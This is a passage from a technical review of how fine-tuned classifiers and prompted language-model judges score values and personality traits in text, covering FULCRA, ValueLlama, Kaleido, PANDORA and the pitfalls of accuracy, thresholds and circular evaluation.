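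DeBERTa-large's overall accuracy of 82.7% is the plain average of its accuracies on the ten values, so it gets an average of about 1.7 of the ten labels wrong per reply. The errors fall mostly on the values that come up often in this data. Without stimulation, hedonism and tradition, which come up less often, the average drops to 77.4%. This accuracy is a weak basis for judging a single reply. Averages over many replies are safer, provided the errors don't all go in the same direction.

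Yao and colleagues also tested the Llama-2-7B version of their evaluator on new replies. They put 500 more red-teaming questions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, two Llama-2 models and Vicuna-13B, and compared the value scores with two existing measures of safety: a reward model (trained to predict which replies people prefer) and ChatGPT's judgments. Both measures ranked the two GPT models highest and Vicuna-13B lowest. The evaluator also gave Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B lower scores than the GPT models on security, conformity, benevolence and universalism. This is some evidence that the scores are valid for replies from models outside the dataset. But a classifier that only detected harmful replies would have passed the same test, because those four values are associated with safety in FULCRA.

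### When high accuracy means little

The high accuracies on stimulation may mean little, because the value seldom comes up in this data. An invented example shows how empty such a figure can be. Suppose 1,000 replies have labels for stimulation, and 940 of them (94%) have the label 0. A working scorer produces these results:

| Correct label | Replies | Scored −1 | Scored 0 | Scored +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
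| −1 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 940 | 25 | 900 | 15 |
| +1 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

It finds half of the replies that oppose stimulation and half of those that support it, and its accuracy is (20 + 900 + 10) / 1,000, or 93%. A scorer that always outputs 0 finds none of these replies but has a higher accuracy, 94%.

The order reverses under macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The working scorer has F1 scores of 0.47 for −1, 0.96 for 0 and 0.44 for +1, so its macro F1 is 0.63. The scorer that always answers 0 has an F1 of 0.97 on that label and 0 on the other two, so its macro F1 is 0.32.

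The FULCRA results for rare values look similar. On hedonism, all five models have accuracies between 93.5% and 94.4%, and the highest belongs to BART-large, the weakest model overall. If the models were distinguishing replies that support hedonism from those that oppose it, the better models should score higher, as they do on security. More likely, about 94% of the labels are 0 and all five models predict 0 nearly every time. Yao and colleagues use accuracy as their measure, which can't show whether this is the case. Before using this scorer to test whether a subject model encourages pleasure-seeking, a researcher should check its recall on the few replies labeled −1 or +1.

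### Thresholds and value hierarchies

Rare values also make the choice of threshold important. A classifier trained on few positive examples of a value rarely gives that value a probability above 0.5, so the default threshold misses most cases. Yeste and Rosso studied this problem with DeBERTa-base on 74,231 machine-translated English sentences from the shared benchmark ValueEval'24. All sentences from the same source text were in the same data split, so the test sentences came from texts that the classifier had not been trained on. The benchmark distinguishes values that are attained from values that are constrained, but Yeste and Rosso merged the two, so their labels indicate only whether a value is relevant.

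For each label, they tried every threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 on the validation data (sentences set aside for such choices). They picked the threshold with the highest recall among those with a precision of at least 0.40, then used it unchanged in the test.

Yeste and Rosso also studied whether Schwartz's circle can help a classifier. Besides the two familiar oppositions, the refined theory divides the circle into growth against self-protection and into social against personal focus. They trained classifiers to detect these eight broad categories and tested a "presence gate", a classifier that runs first and predicts whether a sentence expresses any value. If it predicts that the sentence doesn't, every later output is set to 0. The table gives macro F1 on the test set, averaged over the two sides of each pair.

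| Pair | Plain model, threshold 0.5 | Plain model, tuned | Best system without gate | Best system with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth / self-protection | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Social / personal focus | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Openness to change / conservation | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Self-transcendence / self-enhancement | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

According to the abstract, threshold tuning raises scores for social and personal focus from 0.41 to 0.57. In the detailed results, tuning raises the plain model's scores only from 0.41 to 0.43. The systems that reach 0.57 also have extra inputs, such as the names of people and organisations in the sentence or scores from a list of words linked to worry. For openness and conservation, tuning made the plain model worse. Openness appears in only about 8% of sentences, and a threshold chosen on so few positive examples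 may not work well on new text. The evidence for tuning is stronger on the 19 narrow values, where Yeste and Rosso report significant gains over a threshold of 0.5 in every group of values they tested.

The gate gave no advantage on the full test set, although it had seemed to work very well during development. Macro F1 for growth and self-protection was 0.77 on validation sentences that passed the gate, compared with 0.58 on all sentences without a gate. But the gate had removed many of the sentences that express no value, which made the remaining task easier.

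They also used the broad categories as gates for the 19 values. If the classifier for conservation answers no, for example, the system sets tradition to 0, however probable tradition looked on its own:

final score for v = p(v) if p(c) ≥ τ, otherwise 0

where c is the broad category that contains the value v, and τ is the threshold for that category. Such a gate can remove false alarms, but it can never add a correct detection. Suppose that a value classifier finds 60 of 100 sentences about tradition, and the conservation gate is open for 80% of those 60. Only 48 remain. In the experiment, the ungated system had the higher macro F1 in seven of the eight categories, by margins of 0.004 to 0.018. Schwartz's theory may well be right about how values relate, but a hard rule built on it turns one classifier's mistakes into mistakes for all the values below it. A softer version, in which a doubtful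 category only lowers the scores of its values, might do better. Yeste and Rosso did not test one.

Averaging the probabilities of several models helped more reliably. It raised macro F1 from 0.286 to 0.303 for the growth values and from 0.321 to 0.342 for the self-protection values. Adding a generative model, Gemma 2 9B, raised the self-protection score to 0.353, although Gemma alone did worse than the encoders. All the experiments used a single random seed, and Yeste and Rosso advise caution about differences of less than one or two points, which include several of these gains.

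Even the best of these scores are low. Detecting 19 values in single sentences is hard, partly because a sentence often contains too little information. The precision floor of 0.40 allows up to six in ten detections to be wrong, which can distort counts of values in model replies. A scorer with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.60 flags 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 times as many sentences as it should, so a subject model would seem to express the value 50% more often than it does. For counting, it is better to choose the threshold at which precision equals recall, because misses and false alarms then cancel out in the total. This works only if the value is about as common in the replies as in the validation data.

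### Why one personality classifier scores 94% and another near 50%

Encoder classifiers for personality have produced very different results. Li and colleagues trained theirs on PsychGenerator, which they describe as 846,304 Facebook posts with the Big Five scores of the people who wrote them. Fu and colleagues trained LUKE on PANDORA, the Reddit dataset, and used different people's text for training and testing. Their texts were one to five sentences long, and they counted a prediction as correct if it fell on the right side of the median.

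| Trait | RoBERTa-large on PsychGenerator, accuracy | LUKE on PANDORA, accuracy | LUKE on PANDORA, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 93.7% | 50.1% | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 94.2% | 52.5% | 0.13 |
| Extraversion | 93.4% | 67.2% | 0.41 |
| Agreeableness | 93.4% | 47.7% | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 94.3% | 53.9% | 0.11 |

With scores split at the median, guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so LUKE learned something about extraversion and almost nothing about the other four traits. Its accuracy on the MBTI pairs ranged from 49% to 59%. Even the extraversion result needs some caution, because a correlation of 0.41 from a few sentences is slightly higher than the 0.39 that Gjurković and colleagues got from up to 1,000 comments per person. Each user in the test set can supply many short texts with the same label, so a few users who write a lot may have had a large influence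 on the result.

The PsychGenerator figures are too good to be what they seem. If predicted and true scores both follow a bell curve and the cut is at the median, a correlation of r gives an accuracy of

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

An accuracy of 94% then requires a correlation of about 0.98. If Li and colleagues left out the middle third of the posts, as they did when training their text generators, a correlation of roughly 0.88 would be enough. Both correlations are far above the 0.42 to 0.48 that Novikov and colleagues consider the credible limit for predicting questionnaire scores from everything a person has written. Nobody could work out five questionnaire scores from the PsychGenerator post whose writer asks who has time to eat and settles for a can of frosting.

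The explanation probably lies in how the labels were made. Li and colleagues credit PsychGenerator to the work published as *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a way to label posts without giving their authors a questionnaire. Vu and colleagues started with a separate group of people who had taken one and whose social media text was available. For each person they measured how much the text drew on 2,000 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together on Facebook. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the person's Big Five scores from these topics, and applied the same model to single posts by other people:

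ψ = Wx

Here x describes the words in the post, W holds the weights from the linear model, and ψ is the resulting set of five trait scores. If topics about parties have a positive weight for extraversion, a post about a party gets a higher extraversion score, whoever wrote it.

With labels like these, the post alone determines the label. RoBERTa only has to reproduce a formula that adds up word weights, which a large encoder with hundreds of thousands of examples can do almost perfectly. It doesn't have to infer anything about the author, so the 94% would measure how closely one model imitates another.

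This is an inference, because the two descriptions of the data don't match. Vu and colleagues write of 681,288 blog posts and 500,000 tweets, not Facebook posts, and Li and colleagues state that the scores belong to the authors. They may have used a different version of the data. Still, their own follow-up experiment fits the explanation. They retrained the same kind of classifier on Essays, where the labels do come from each writer's questionnaire, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. They conclude that Essays is a poor fit for RoBERTa, because its texts are long and introspective. Length and the small number of essays may have played a part, but PANDORA has short, casual texts and the results there were no better. (One sentence in their appendix gives 54% to 58% for PsychGenerator as well. It contradicts the main results and is probably a slip.)

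*Online reading habits can reveal personality traits towards detecting psychological microtargeting* supports the same conclusion, also with real questionnaire scores. The researchers gave a Big Five questionnaire to 1,105 Reddit users from fiction-writing communities and trained BERT to predict their scores from what they had written. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.33, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 61% when scores are split at the median.

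Labels computed from words can still be useful. Vu and colleagues trained a text generator on such labels and asked two personality psychologists to sort its output into low, neutral and high levels of each trait. The psychologists were right 87.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The task was fairly easy, because they saw five texts for each judgement and the generator had aimed for extreme levels, three standard deviations from the average. Still, the result shows that the word weights capture something that experts recognise as personality. A scorer trained on such labels measures whether a reply uses words typical of, for example, extraverted people. That is a sensible thing to measure in a subject model, which has no questionnaire score of its own to recover, but the 94% does not mean that the scorer identifies personality with 94% accuracy.

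More recent systems have scored higher on PANDORA. *Ask, Answer, and Detect* (2025) reports an average macro F1 of 82.7 out of 100 on the four MBTI pairs, with 95.5 on sensing against intuition, again using separate users for training and testing. Its system, ROME, has a language model answer questionnaire items in the role of the user, and learns from the answers. An earlier method that focuses on emotion averaged 62.6 on the same data. These results are not directly comparable with LUKE's, which came from a few sentences at a time. Some of the gain may also come from users mentioning their own type, since many posted on forums about personality types.

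For the Big Five, encoders have not clearly outperformed much simpler methods. The deep learning models that Gjurković and colleagues tried in 2020 performed poorly. In 2025, Gjurković set new records for all five traits with a model that used counts of single words and a few added features.

### When a generator and its scorer learn from the same data

Li and colleagues built their classifier to check their own text generators, not to study existing models. They had trained the generators to write posts with a high or low level of a given trait. The generators and the classifier used the same PsychGenerator posts, split the same way into training and test data.

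According to the classifier, the generators' posts matched the intended level 80.4% of the time, compared with 59.2% for GPT-4o-mini, which had to complete a post from the same first five words. The comparison is circular because the generators and the classifier were trained on the same posts, so the test can't separate skill at expressing a trait from familiarity with one dataset's patterns. Suppose that posts about the weekend happen to have high extraversion scores in PsychGenerator. A generator trained on them would learn to mention the weekend when it should sound extraverted, and the classifier would count that as extraversion. GPT-4o-mini hasn't learned this pattern, so it could write something that any reader would call outgoing and still get a low score.

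The generators' lead over GPT-4o-mini also depends on the task. When GPT-4o-mini received a topic and wrote the whole post itself, its score rose to 78.5%, only two points behind the generators. It scored higher than they did on agreeableness (85.5% to 81.0%) and neuroticism (84.0% to 78.5%).

Human judges avoid this circularity because their ratings don't depend on the classifier. Li and colleagues had two graduate students compare 200 replies from the finished BIG5-CHAT dataset with replies by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had only been told which trait to show. The students found the trait clearer in the BIG5-CHAT reply in 50.3% of cases, less clear in 10%, and equally clear in the rest. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50. These ratings support the claim that the method works.

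In *StyEmp*, human judges disagreed with the scorer. Fu and colleagues wanted a chatbot that gives sympathetic replies in a consistent personality. They used the three LUKE outputs that had worked best on PANDORA: extraversion, MBTI introversion and MBTI thinking. The chatbot wrote five candidate replies for each conversation. LUKE scored these candidates and earlier replies by the person whose personality the chatbot was supposed to match. Fu and colleagues then trained the chatbot further to favour the candidates whose scores were closest to those of the earlier replies.

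Fu and colleagues used LUKE again to measure the outcome, correlating its scores for the chatbot's replies with its scores for the replies that people had actually written. The extra training raised the correlation from 0.168 to 0.176 for extraversion and introversion together, and from 0.201 to 0.209 for thinking. Crowdworkers also read the person's earlier replies and rated from 1 to 5 how well the chatbot matched them. They gave it 3.25 without the extra training and 3.18 with it. The difference is small, but the ratings show no sign of the improvement that LUKE's scores had shown. Fu and colleagues attribute this to LUKE's errors, and they plan to replace its predictions with personality labels from annotators.

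## Fine-tuned language models as scorers, and prompted judges as the alternative

An encoder classifier needs an output layer built for its labels, whereas a generative language model can output a label such as "support" as ordinary text. A generative model trained further on labelled examples is a fine-tuned large language model (LLM) scorer. Many studies from 2026 instead use a prompted judge, which gets no such training.

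### How a generated word becomes a score

ValueLlama, the scorer that Ye and colleagues trained from Llama-3-8B, gets a prompt with a sentence, the name of a value and an instruction to output "support", "oppose" or, if the answer depends on context, "either". The model doesn't have to write anything. The software looks up the probabilities of the three labels and ignores all the other tokens. If a label consists of several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs:

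p(label | prompt) = Πₖ p(tₖ | prompt, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Here tₖ is the k-th token of the label. Fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as for encoders, with the text of the correct label as the target. The model therefore learns both the judgement and the answer format, and nearly all the probability moves onto the permitted labels.

Updating all eight billion weights of such a model takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze the original weights and add a small correction to some of the weight matrices:

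W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. With the rank r set to 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many, and training changes only these. Ye and colleagues used a variant called QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights to about four bits each, so eight billion weights fit into roughly 4 GB instead of 16 GB.

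The bigger gain for value research is that the value is written into the prompt, so ValueLlama accepts any value that has a name. A multi-label encoder can't score frugality unless someone retrains it with an extra output. The FULCRA evaluator, which isn't generative, also takes a definition of the value as input and could be given a new one. But it was trained on only ten definitions, so there is little reason to expect good results on an eleventh. A scorer trained on thousands of value names has a better chance of handling a new value well.

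### Kaleido

Sorensen and colleagues built Kaleido from Flan-T5, a family of language models that encode an input and then generate a text answer. They trained it on ValuePrism, their dataset of everyday situations with GPT-4's labels. Kaleido learned four tasks at once:

| Task | Input | Output | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | A situation | A value, right or duty that bears on it | 175,000 |
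| Relevance | A situation and a value | Yes or no | 349,000 |
| Valence | A situation and a value | Supports, opposes or either | 175,000 |
| Explanation | A situation and a value | A sentence on how they are connected | 175,000 |

Training the main version of Kaleido, which has 3 billion weights, took 19 hours on two GPUs. The relevance and valence scores are label probabilities, and they shift with small changes in the situation. For "Leticia kisses Marco", Kaleido rates consent as relevant and as something that could support or oppose the action. It rates consent as opposing the action if the sentence adds that Marco doesn't agree, and rates health as relevant too if the sentence adds that he is sick.

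Kaleido can also combine these tasks. For a new situation, it generates 100 candidates, drops those with low relevance scores, removes near-duplicates and outputs the rest. Crowdworkers compared lists from the 3-billion-parameter version with GPT-4's for 200 situations and preferred Kaleido's 55.5% of the time. Length probably explains part of this preference, since Kaleido's lists averaged 8.2 entries and GPT-4's averaged 7.0. When Sorensen and colleagues limited Kaleido to five entries, crowdworkers preferred its lists 39.0% of the time.

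The small model nearly matched its teacher, GPT-4, at labeling valence. Crowdworkers accepted 92.0% of its labels on 700 test entries and 93.1% of GPT-4's. They accepted 72.3% of the labels from the smallest version, which has 60 million weights.

Kaleido's relevance scores agreed much less with people's judgments. Sorensen and colleagues asked 18 people per entry whether it was relevant, and correlated the share who said yes with Kaleido's relevance score. The correlations were between 0.25 and 0.31 for the five model sizes, and the largest model had the lowest. The researchers say the likely reason is that Kaleido learned to predict which values GPT-4 would list, rather than which ones people would find relevant. If the test entries all came from GPT-4's own lists, few were clearly irrelevant, which would also lower the correlation. A relevance score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that nine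 people in ten would find the value relevant.

Kaleido is also designed for descriptions of actions, such as telling a lie to protect a friend. A chatbot's reply to a question about careers or cooking often doesn't describe an action.

### ValueLlama

Ye and colleagues trained ValueLlama to score statements that express an opinion or attitude. They trained it on ValuePrism and on ValueBench, a collection of about 2,000 questionnaire items from 44 psychological inventories, covering 453 values. An item and the value it was written to measure form a relevant pair, and they drew an equal number of irrelevant pairs at random. The valence label depends on whether agreeing with the item counts for or against the value.

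For a statement s and a value v, the scoring rule is

w = p(support | v, s) − p(oppose | v, s)

provided that the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the predicted valence is "support" or "oppose". Otherwise the value counts as unmeasured. The table applies the rule to one of the paper's example statements, "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities", with invented probabilities:

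| Value | Relevant | Support | Oppose | Either | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.93 |
| Power | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.55 |
| Self-direction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | Unmeasured |
| Hedonism | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Unmeasured |

An unmeasured value is a gap in the data, whereas FULCRA labels a value 0 when it has no connection to the text. The difference affects averages over statements, which Ye and colleagues use, because zeros, unlike gaps, pull an average towards the middle.

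A score of +0.93 means the model is confident that the statement supports universalism, not that the support is strong. A mild but unambiguous endorsement can score higher than a passionate one with a qualification.

To test ValueLlama on unfamiliar values, Ye and colleagues kept 50 ValueBench values and their 200 items out of training, and made sure that ValuePrism didn't contain those values either. They gave all three models the same prompt, without examples:

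| Model | Relevance accuracy | Valence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kaleido | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| ValueLlama | 90.0% | 91.5% |

This is decent evidence that a scorer can handle values it wasn't trained on. But the valence figures are less impressive than they look, because 146 of the 200 items support their value, so a scorer that always answers "support" would get 73%. ValueLlama's lead over GPT-4 Turbo on valence is eight items, and a different sample of 200 items could shrink or remove it.

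The test also favours ValueLlama. The items are short questionnaire statements from the same benchmark that supplied part of its training data, so it had already seen the style of the items, though not the values. Kaleido was trained on descriptions of situations, in a different prompt format. GPT-4 Turbo was not trained for the task, and its prompt identified the value only by name. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts for a stronger model might do as well as fine-tuning, and they argue for ValueLlama mainly because it is small and open.

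Naming a value without defining it is a problem for ValueLlama too. Schwartz uses "conformity" to mean restraint, but in everyday English the word suggests going along with the crowd. When Ye and colleagues scored the free-text answers of 17 language models from 2024 or earlier, none came out in favour of conformity. In FULCRA, where the labelling prompts defined the theory, most safe replies supported conformity. The two studies asked very different questions, so the missing definition may not fully explain the difference. It would still be worth running such a scorer once with the name and once with the definition to see how much the results change.

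### One set of interviews, several methods

A larger model is not always a better classifier. Yeste and Rosso tried small language models such as Gemma 2 9B on the ValueEval'24 sentences, and the models did not match DeBERTa with either prompting or QLoRA. For personality, Zhu and colleagues compared the main options on their interview transcripts, using each speaker's Big Five questionnaire scores as the target.

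They prompted GPT-4.1 Mini to rate each trait from 1 to 5, either directly or after reasoning about the tone and wording. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, separately for each trait. RoBERTa-base can't process a whole interview at once, so they cut the transcripts into overlapping chunks, averaged the chunk vectors and trained a regression layer on the result, again with LoRA. They also fitted a simple regression on text embeddings from a model that gets no further training. The table gives the correlations with the questionnaire scores. For the two fine-tuned models, it averages the results at LoRA ranks 8, 16 and 32, because picking the best rank for each trait would overstate their performance.

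| Trait | GPT-4.1 Mini, direct prompt | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.02 | 0.23 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Neuroticism | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.05 |

RoBERTa did best overall and Llama learned essentially nothing, probably because the dataset was small, which Zhu and colleagues also mention. If they split the data for fine-tuning as they did for the embeddings, they trained Llama on about 414 interviews, whereas Kaleido had 874,000 training examples. The test set would then have had only about 104 people, few enough that a method with no skill could easily reach a correlation of 0.15 by chance. RoBERTa's correlation for conscientiousness went from 0.22 at rank 8 to −0.10 at rank 32,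 which looks like noise.

GPT-4.1 Mini had its best correlation on conscientiousness, yet its ratings for that trait were off by more than 1.2 points on average, on a scale that spans four points. The ratings partly captured who was more conscientious than whom, but put people at the wrong level. RoBERTa's average errors stayed below one point for every trait, presumably because its training data reflected how people's scores are distributed. Reasoning step by step didn't improve GPT-4.1 Mini's results.

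### Prompted judges and the Big Five

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, tested prompted judges on a wider range of text. They asked GPT-4 and four small open models whether a trait was present or absent in student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit comments from PANDORA. They tested all five models with a short prompt, and the four open ones also with a long prompt that described the trait and listed adjectives. The F1 score reached 0.5 for both "present" and "absent" in only 13 of the 135 experiments. Most of those 13 involved agreeableness or openness.

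These models are old now, but their failures are still worth checking for. The long prompt made the models answer "present" more often, whether or not that was correct. This may be due to its wording, which describes in detail what counts as presence but gives only a list of adjectives for absence. Di Cursi and colleagues also describe a Czech study by Derner and colleagues, in which GPT-4 often rated writers "high" on a trait and rarely "low", and its ratings were less accurate than those of the writers' partners.

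Some judges failed to give a usable answer for some texts. With the short prompt, the small model Phi-3 gave no valid label for more than 80% of the essays, but the long prompt eliminated the problem. GPT-4 gave no valid label for 4.8% of the PANDORA comments, apparently because of its safety filters. Di Cursi and colleagues discarded such cases before computing accuracy. In a study of harmful replies, this could seriously distort the results, because the replies lost when a judge refuses to label dangerous text are those that most clearly oppose security. A scorer that uses label probabilities avoids this problem because it gets a number whatever the model would have written.

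The judges could have read the texts correctly and still scored low. To avoid refusals, the short prompt for the open models included an instruction to evaluate "the content of the text, not the person", but the correct answers came from the person's questionnaire. If an introvert wrote a cheerful account of a party, a judge following the instruction should call it extraverted, but the correct answer would be introverted. Anyone scoring a subject model wants to evaluate the content of the text, and this experiment can't measure how well the judges do that.

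### Which values prompted models confuse

A study with labels from readers gives clearer evidence on values. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and prompted models to name the three values that best fit each text. They made 21 runs with different models and excluded one from most analyses because too many of its answers were invalid.

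On average, the models' first choice was correct for 68.3% of the texts, and the correct value was among their top three for 89.2%. Gemma-4-26B did best, with a correct first choice for 85.9%. In 50.9% of all errors, the model chose a value next to the correct one on Schwartz's circle, compared with 24.4% when the wrong answers were shuffled at random.

The errors tend to go in one direction:

| Confusion | Share of texts | Share in the opposite direction |
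|---|---|---|
| Universalism labelled as benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity labelled as security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition labelled as conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation labelled as hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

One-sided errors like the first three don't cancel out over many replies. The models recognised fewer than half of the universalism texts (47.5%), often because they misclassified demands for equal treatment as stories about kindness. A subject model that argues for the rights of strangers would therefore seem to care mainly about people close to it. Over the whole set, the predictions overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

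The texts were easier than ordinary ones because Chetvergov and colleagues kept only those to which ValueLlama and a prompted GPT-4.1-mini had assigned the same value, then took the most clear-cut. Before this selection, the two scorers agreed on 14,516 of 43,165 texts, about a third. Some of the disagreement arose because GPT-4.1-mini could answer "none" and ValueLlama's training data was in English. Even so, a fine-tuned scorer and a prompted judge can evidently label the same texts very differently. The task was also hard for people, as two annotators who labelled each text independently chose the same value 62.4% of the time.

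The prompt gave only the names of the values, so better instructions might prevent some of these errors. Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested this in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* with three prompted models of 12, 72 and 123 billion weights on news articles and political manifestos. Their basic prompt already had a one-line definition of each of the 19 values. For each sentence, they added the two most relevant entries from a collection of 58 short texts, which explain, for example, how caring for people close to you differs from concern for everyone. This improved the results for every model, and random entries from the same collection didn't help them in the same way. Neither giving the models the whole document nor using a larger model consistently improved the results.

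### How closely judges match human readers

Researchers who use a prompted judge usually compare it with a few human raters first. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, had GPT-4o score ten models' replies to dilemmas in which two Schwartz values conflict. On a sample of 150 replies, GPT-4o's scores for how far a reply follows a value correlated at 0.75 with those of three students. The students' scores correlated at 0.76 with one another.

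Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, got a much lower figure. GPT-4o-mini rated a language model's advice from 1 to 6 for each of 19 values, and 51 people rated some of the same replies. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.48 over 3,060 pairs. The choice of judge may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differed. Zhang and colleagues scored only the two values that each dilemma was about, and in many of their prompts the subject model had to argue for one side, which makes the value easy to detect. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also asked about values that their relevance labeller had judged irrelevant. People still saw traces of these values, rating them 3.2 out of 6 on average.

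Matching human ratings is an unclear target when the raters disagree. *Whose Values?* (2025) collected 32,370 annotations of social media posts from 1,079 people, using Schwartz's values, and reports low agreement both between people and between people and methods based on language models. The results in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) seem more encouraging. On 4,503 posts with at least four annotators each, a prompted judge's typical error against the average human rating was 1.45, compared with 1.74 for a single annotator.

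Both results can be true, because a judge can have the smallest error without agreeing with any reader. Suppose that two readers rate a post 1 for tradition and two rate it 5. A judge that answers 3 matches the average exactly, while each reader is 2.7 points away from the average of the other three. A judge that approximates the average reader may be enough for comparing subject models. But a judge can beat individual annotators on this measure partly by avoiding extreme ratings, which would also make subject models look more alike.

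### Choosing between them

The main advantage of a prompted judge is that it needs no training data, and adding a value takes only a sentence in the prompt. It still needs a labelled sample to check it against. Running costs depend on the number of prompts as well as the size of the model. ValueLlama needs up to two prompts for each statement and value, so scoring 10,000 replies with ten statements each on ten values can take up to two million short prompts. The judge that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used rates a whole reply on all 19 values in one call, so the same replies would take 10,000 calls.

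Reproducibility depends more on whether the weights are available than on whether the model was fine-tuned. An open model with a fixed prompt is as repeatable as ValueLlama. Di Cursi and colleagues mention a 2023 study that identifies its judge only as ChatGPT, accessed on 30 January 2023, and nobody can run that model today. Zhu and colleagues give the dated version of GPT-4.1 Mini, so an exact rerun is possible for as long as OpenAI offers it.

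Updating the judge in the middle of a project is risky, even if the new version is more accurate. Chetvergov and colleagues found that the error patterns of models from the same family were barely more alike (similarity 0.63) than those of models from different families (0.62). One model labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, and another labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation. If a team scores last year's subject model with one judge and this year's with a newer version of that judge, a change in the scores may come entirely from the judge. The team can avoid this problem by keeping the old replies and scoring them again with the new judge.

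Judges may also favour some values over others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-4o rate the logic of their replies from 1 to 5 and told it to ignore which side a reply took. Replies tailored to users who prioritise personal goals, such as power, achievement or excitement, scored 3.68, and those for users who prioritise social goals scored 3.86, although the prompts differed only in the values they named. In the most heavily personalised condition, GPT-4o gave an average of 3.41 and human raters gave 3.88. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o partly marked replies down for the values themselves. Some replies in that condition may also have been worse, since the human raters ranked it last too, though by a much smaller margin.

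Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove such a preference. GPT-4 wrote the ValuePrism labels, so Kaleido and ValueLlama may have inherited its judgments about which values matter in a situation. Researchers can test either type of scorer with pairs of replies that are equally well argued and express their values equally clearly. For example, one reply could favour ambition and the other helping a friend. If the scorer consistently recognises ambition less readily, its scores will understate that value in every subject model.

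## Scoring single statements and scoring whole replies

Researchers have to decide how much text the scoring model reads at a time. Item-level scoring means scoring short statements one at a time and then aggregating the results. Some researchers get these statements by turning questionnaire items into open prompts and collecting the free-text answers. Others extract them from a longer reply written by the subject model. In response-level scoring, the scorer reads the whole reply and outputs one score per trait or value.

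### Free-text answers to questionnaire items

Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022), in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, gave models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 the 50 statements of a Big Five questionnaire, ten for each trait. The models continued each statement rather than rating it, and did so 30 times because the output varies from run to run. One of GPT-2's continuations of "I don't talk a lot" starts with "I'm more of an introvert".

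Karra and colleagues found few texts with personality labels to train on, so they used a model trained for a more general task, natural language inference. Such a model takes in two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers can turn it into a classifier for almost any label by writing the label into the second text. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model has had no training examples for that label. Here the first text was the continuation, and the second was "This response is characterized by extraversion" or the same sentence with "introversion". Comparing the two gives a probability p for extraversion, which Karra and colleagues mapped onto the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 5:

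score = 1 + 4p

This scorer only weighs one end of a trait against the other. A continuation that has nothing to do with extraversion tends to score about 3, and so does one that is sociable in one sentence and withdrawn in the next. The problem gets worse with length. When Karra and colleagues scored samples of the models' training data, most documents with many sentences scored close to 3, so they cut the data into sentences and short paragraphs. They also scored GPT-2's continuations as a whole, by the first sentence only, and by the median of all the sentences. The choice of method changed the distribution of scores for every trait, least for agreeableness and most for openness.

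The questionnaire also affects the scores. Without a prompt, GPT-2's text had almost the same distribution of traits as a sample of the web text it was trained to imitate. With the questionnaire statements as prompts, the two distributions moved apart, most of all for extraversion, where the distance between them (how far the scores in one would have to shift to match the other) rose from 0.05 to 0.63. Karra and colleagues think that the statements bring out traits that GPT-2's mostly factual unprompted text doesn't show. But GPT-2 continues whatever text it gets, and most models of this kind would follow "I don't talk a lot" with something introverted, so part of the score may reflect the questionnaire.

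Asking chat models questions is a more natural way to test them. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) turns questionnaire items into requests for advice. For example, the subject model answers a user who asks whether they should believe in equal rights, instead of rating a statement about equal rights. GPT-4 Turbo then rates from 0 to 10 how far the answer leans towards "yes". If agreeing with an item counts against its value, *ValueBench* subtracts the rating from 10. The score for a value is the average over its items.

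GPT-4 Turbo only has to tell yes from no, because the psychologists who wrote the questionnaire already linked each item to a value. Its relative ratings matched human judgements in 80% of a random sample. However, scores for some values depend on very few answers, such as three for power in the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. Ren and colleagues also used settings that make the output deterministic, so repeating the test would add no information. A subject model that encourages users in whatever they suggest will score high on most values unless enough items are reversed.

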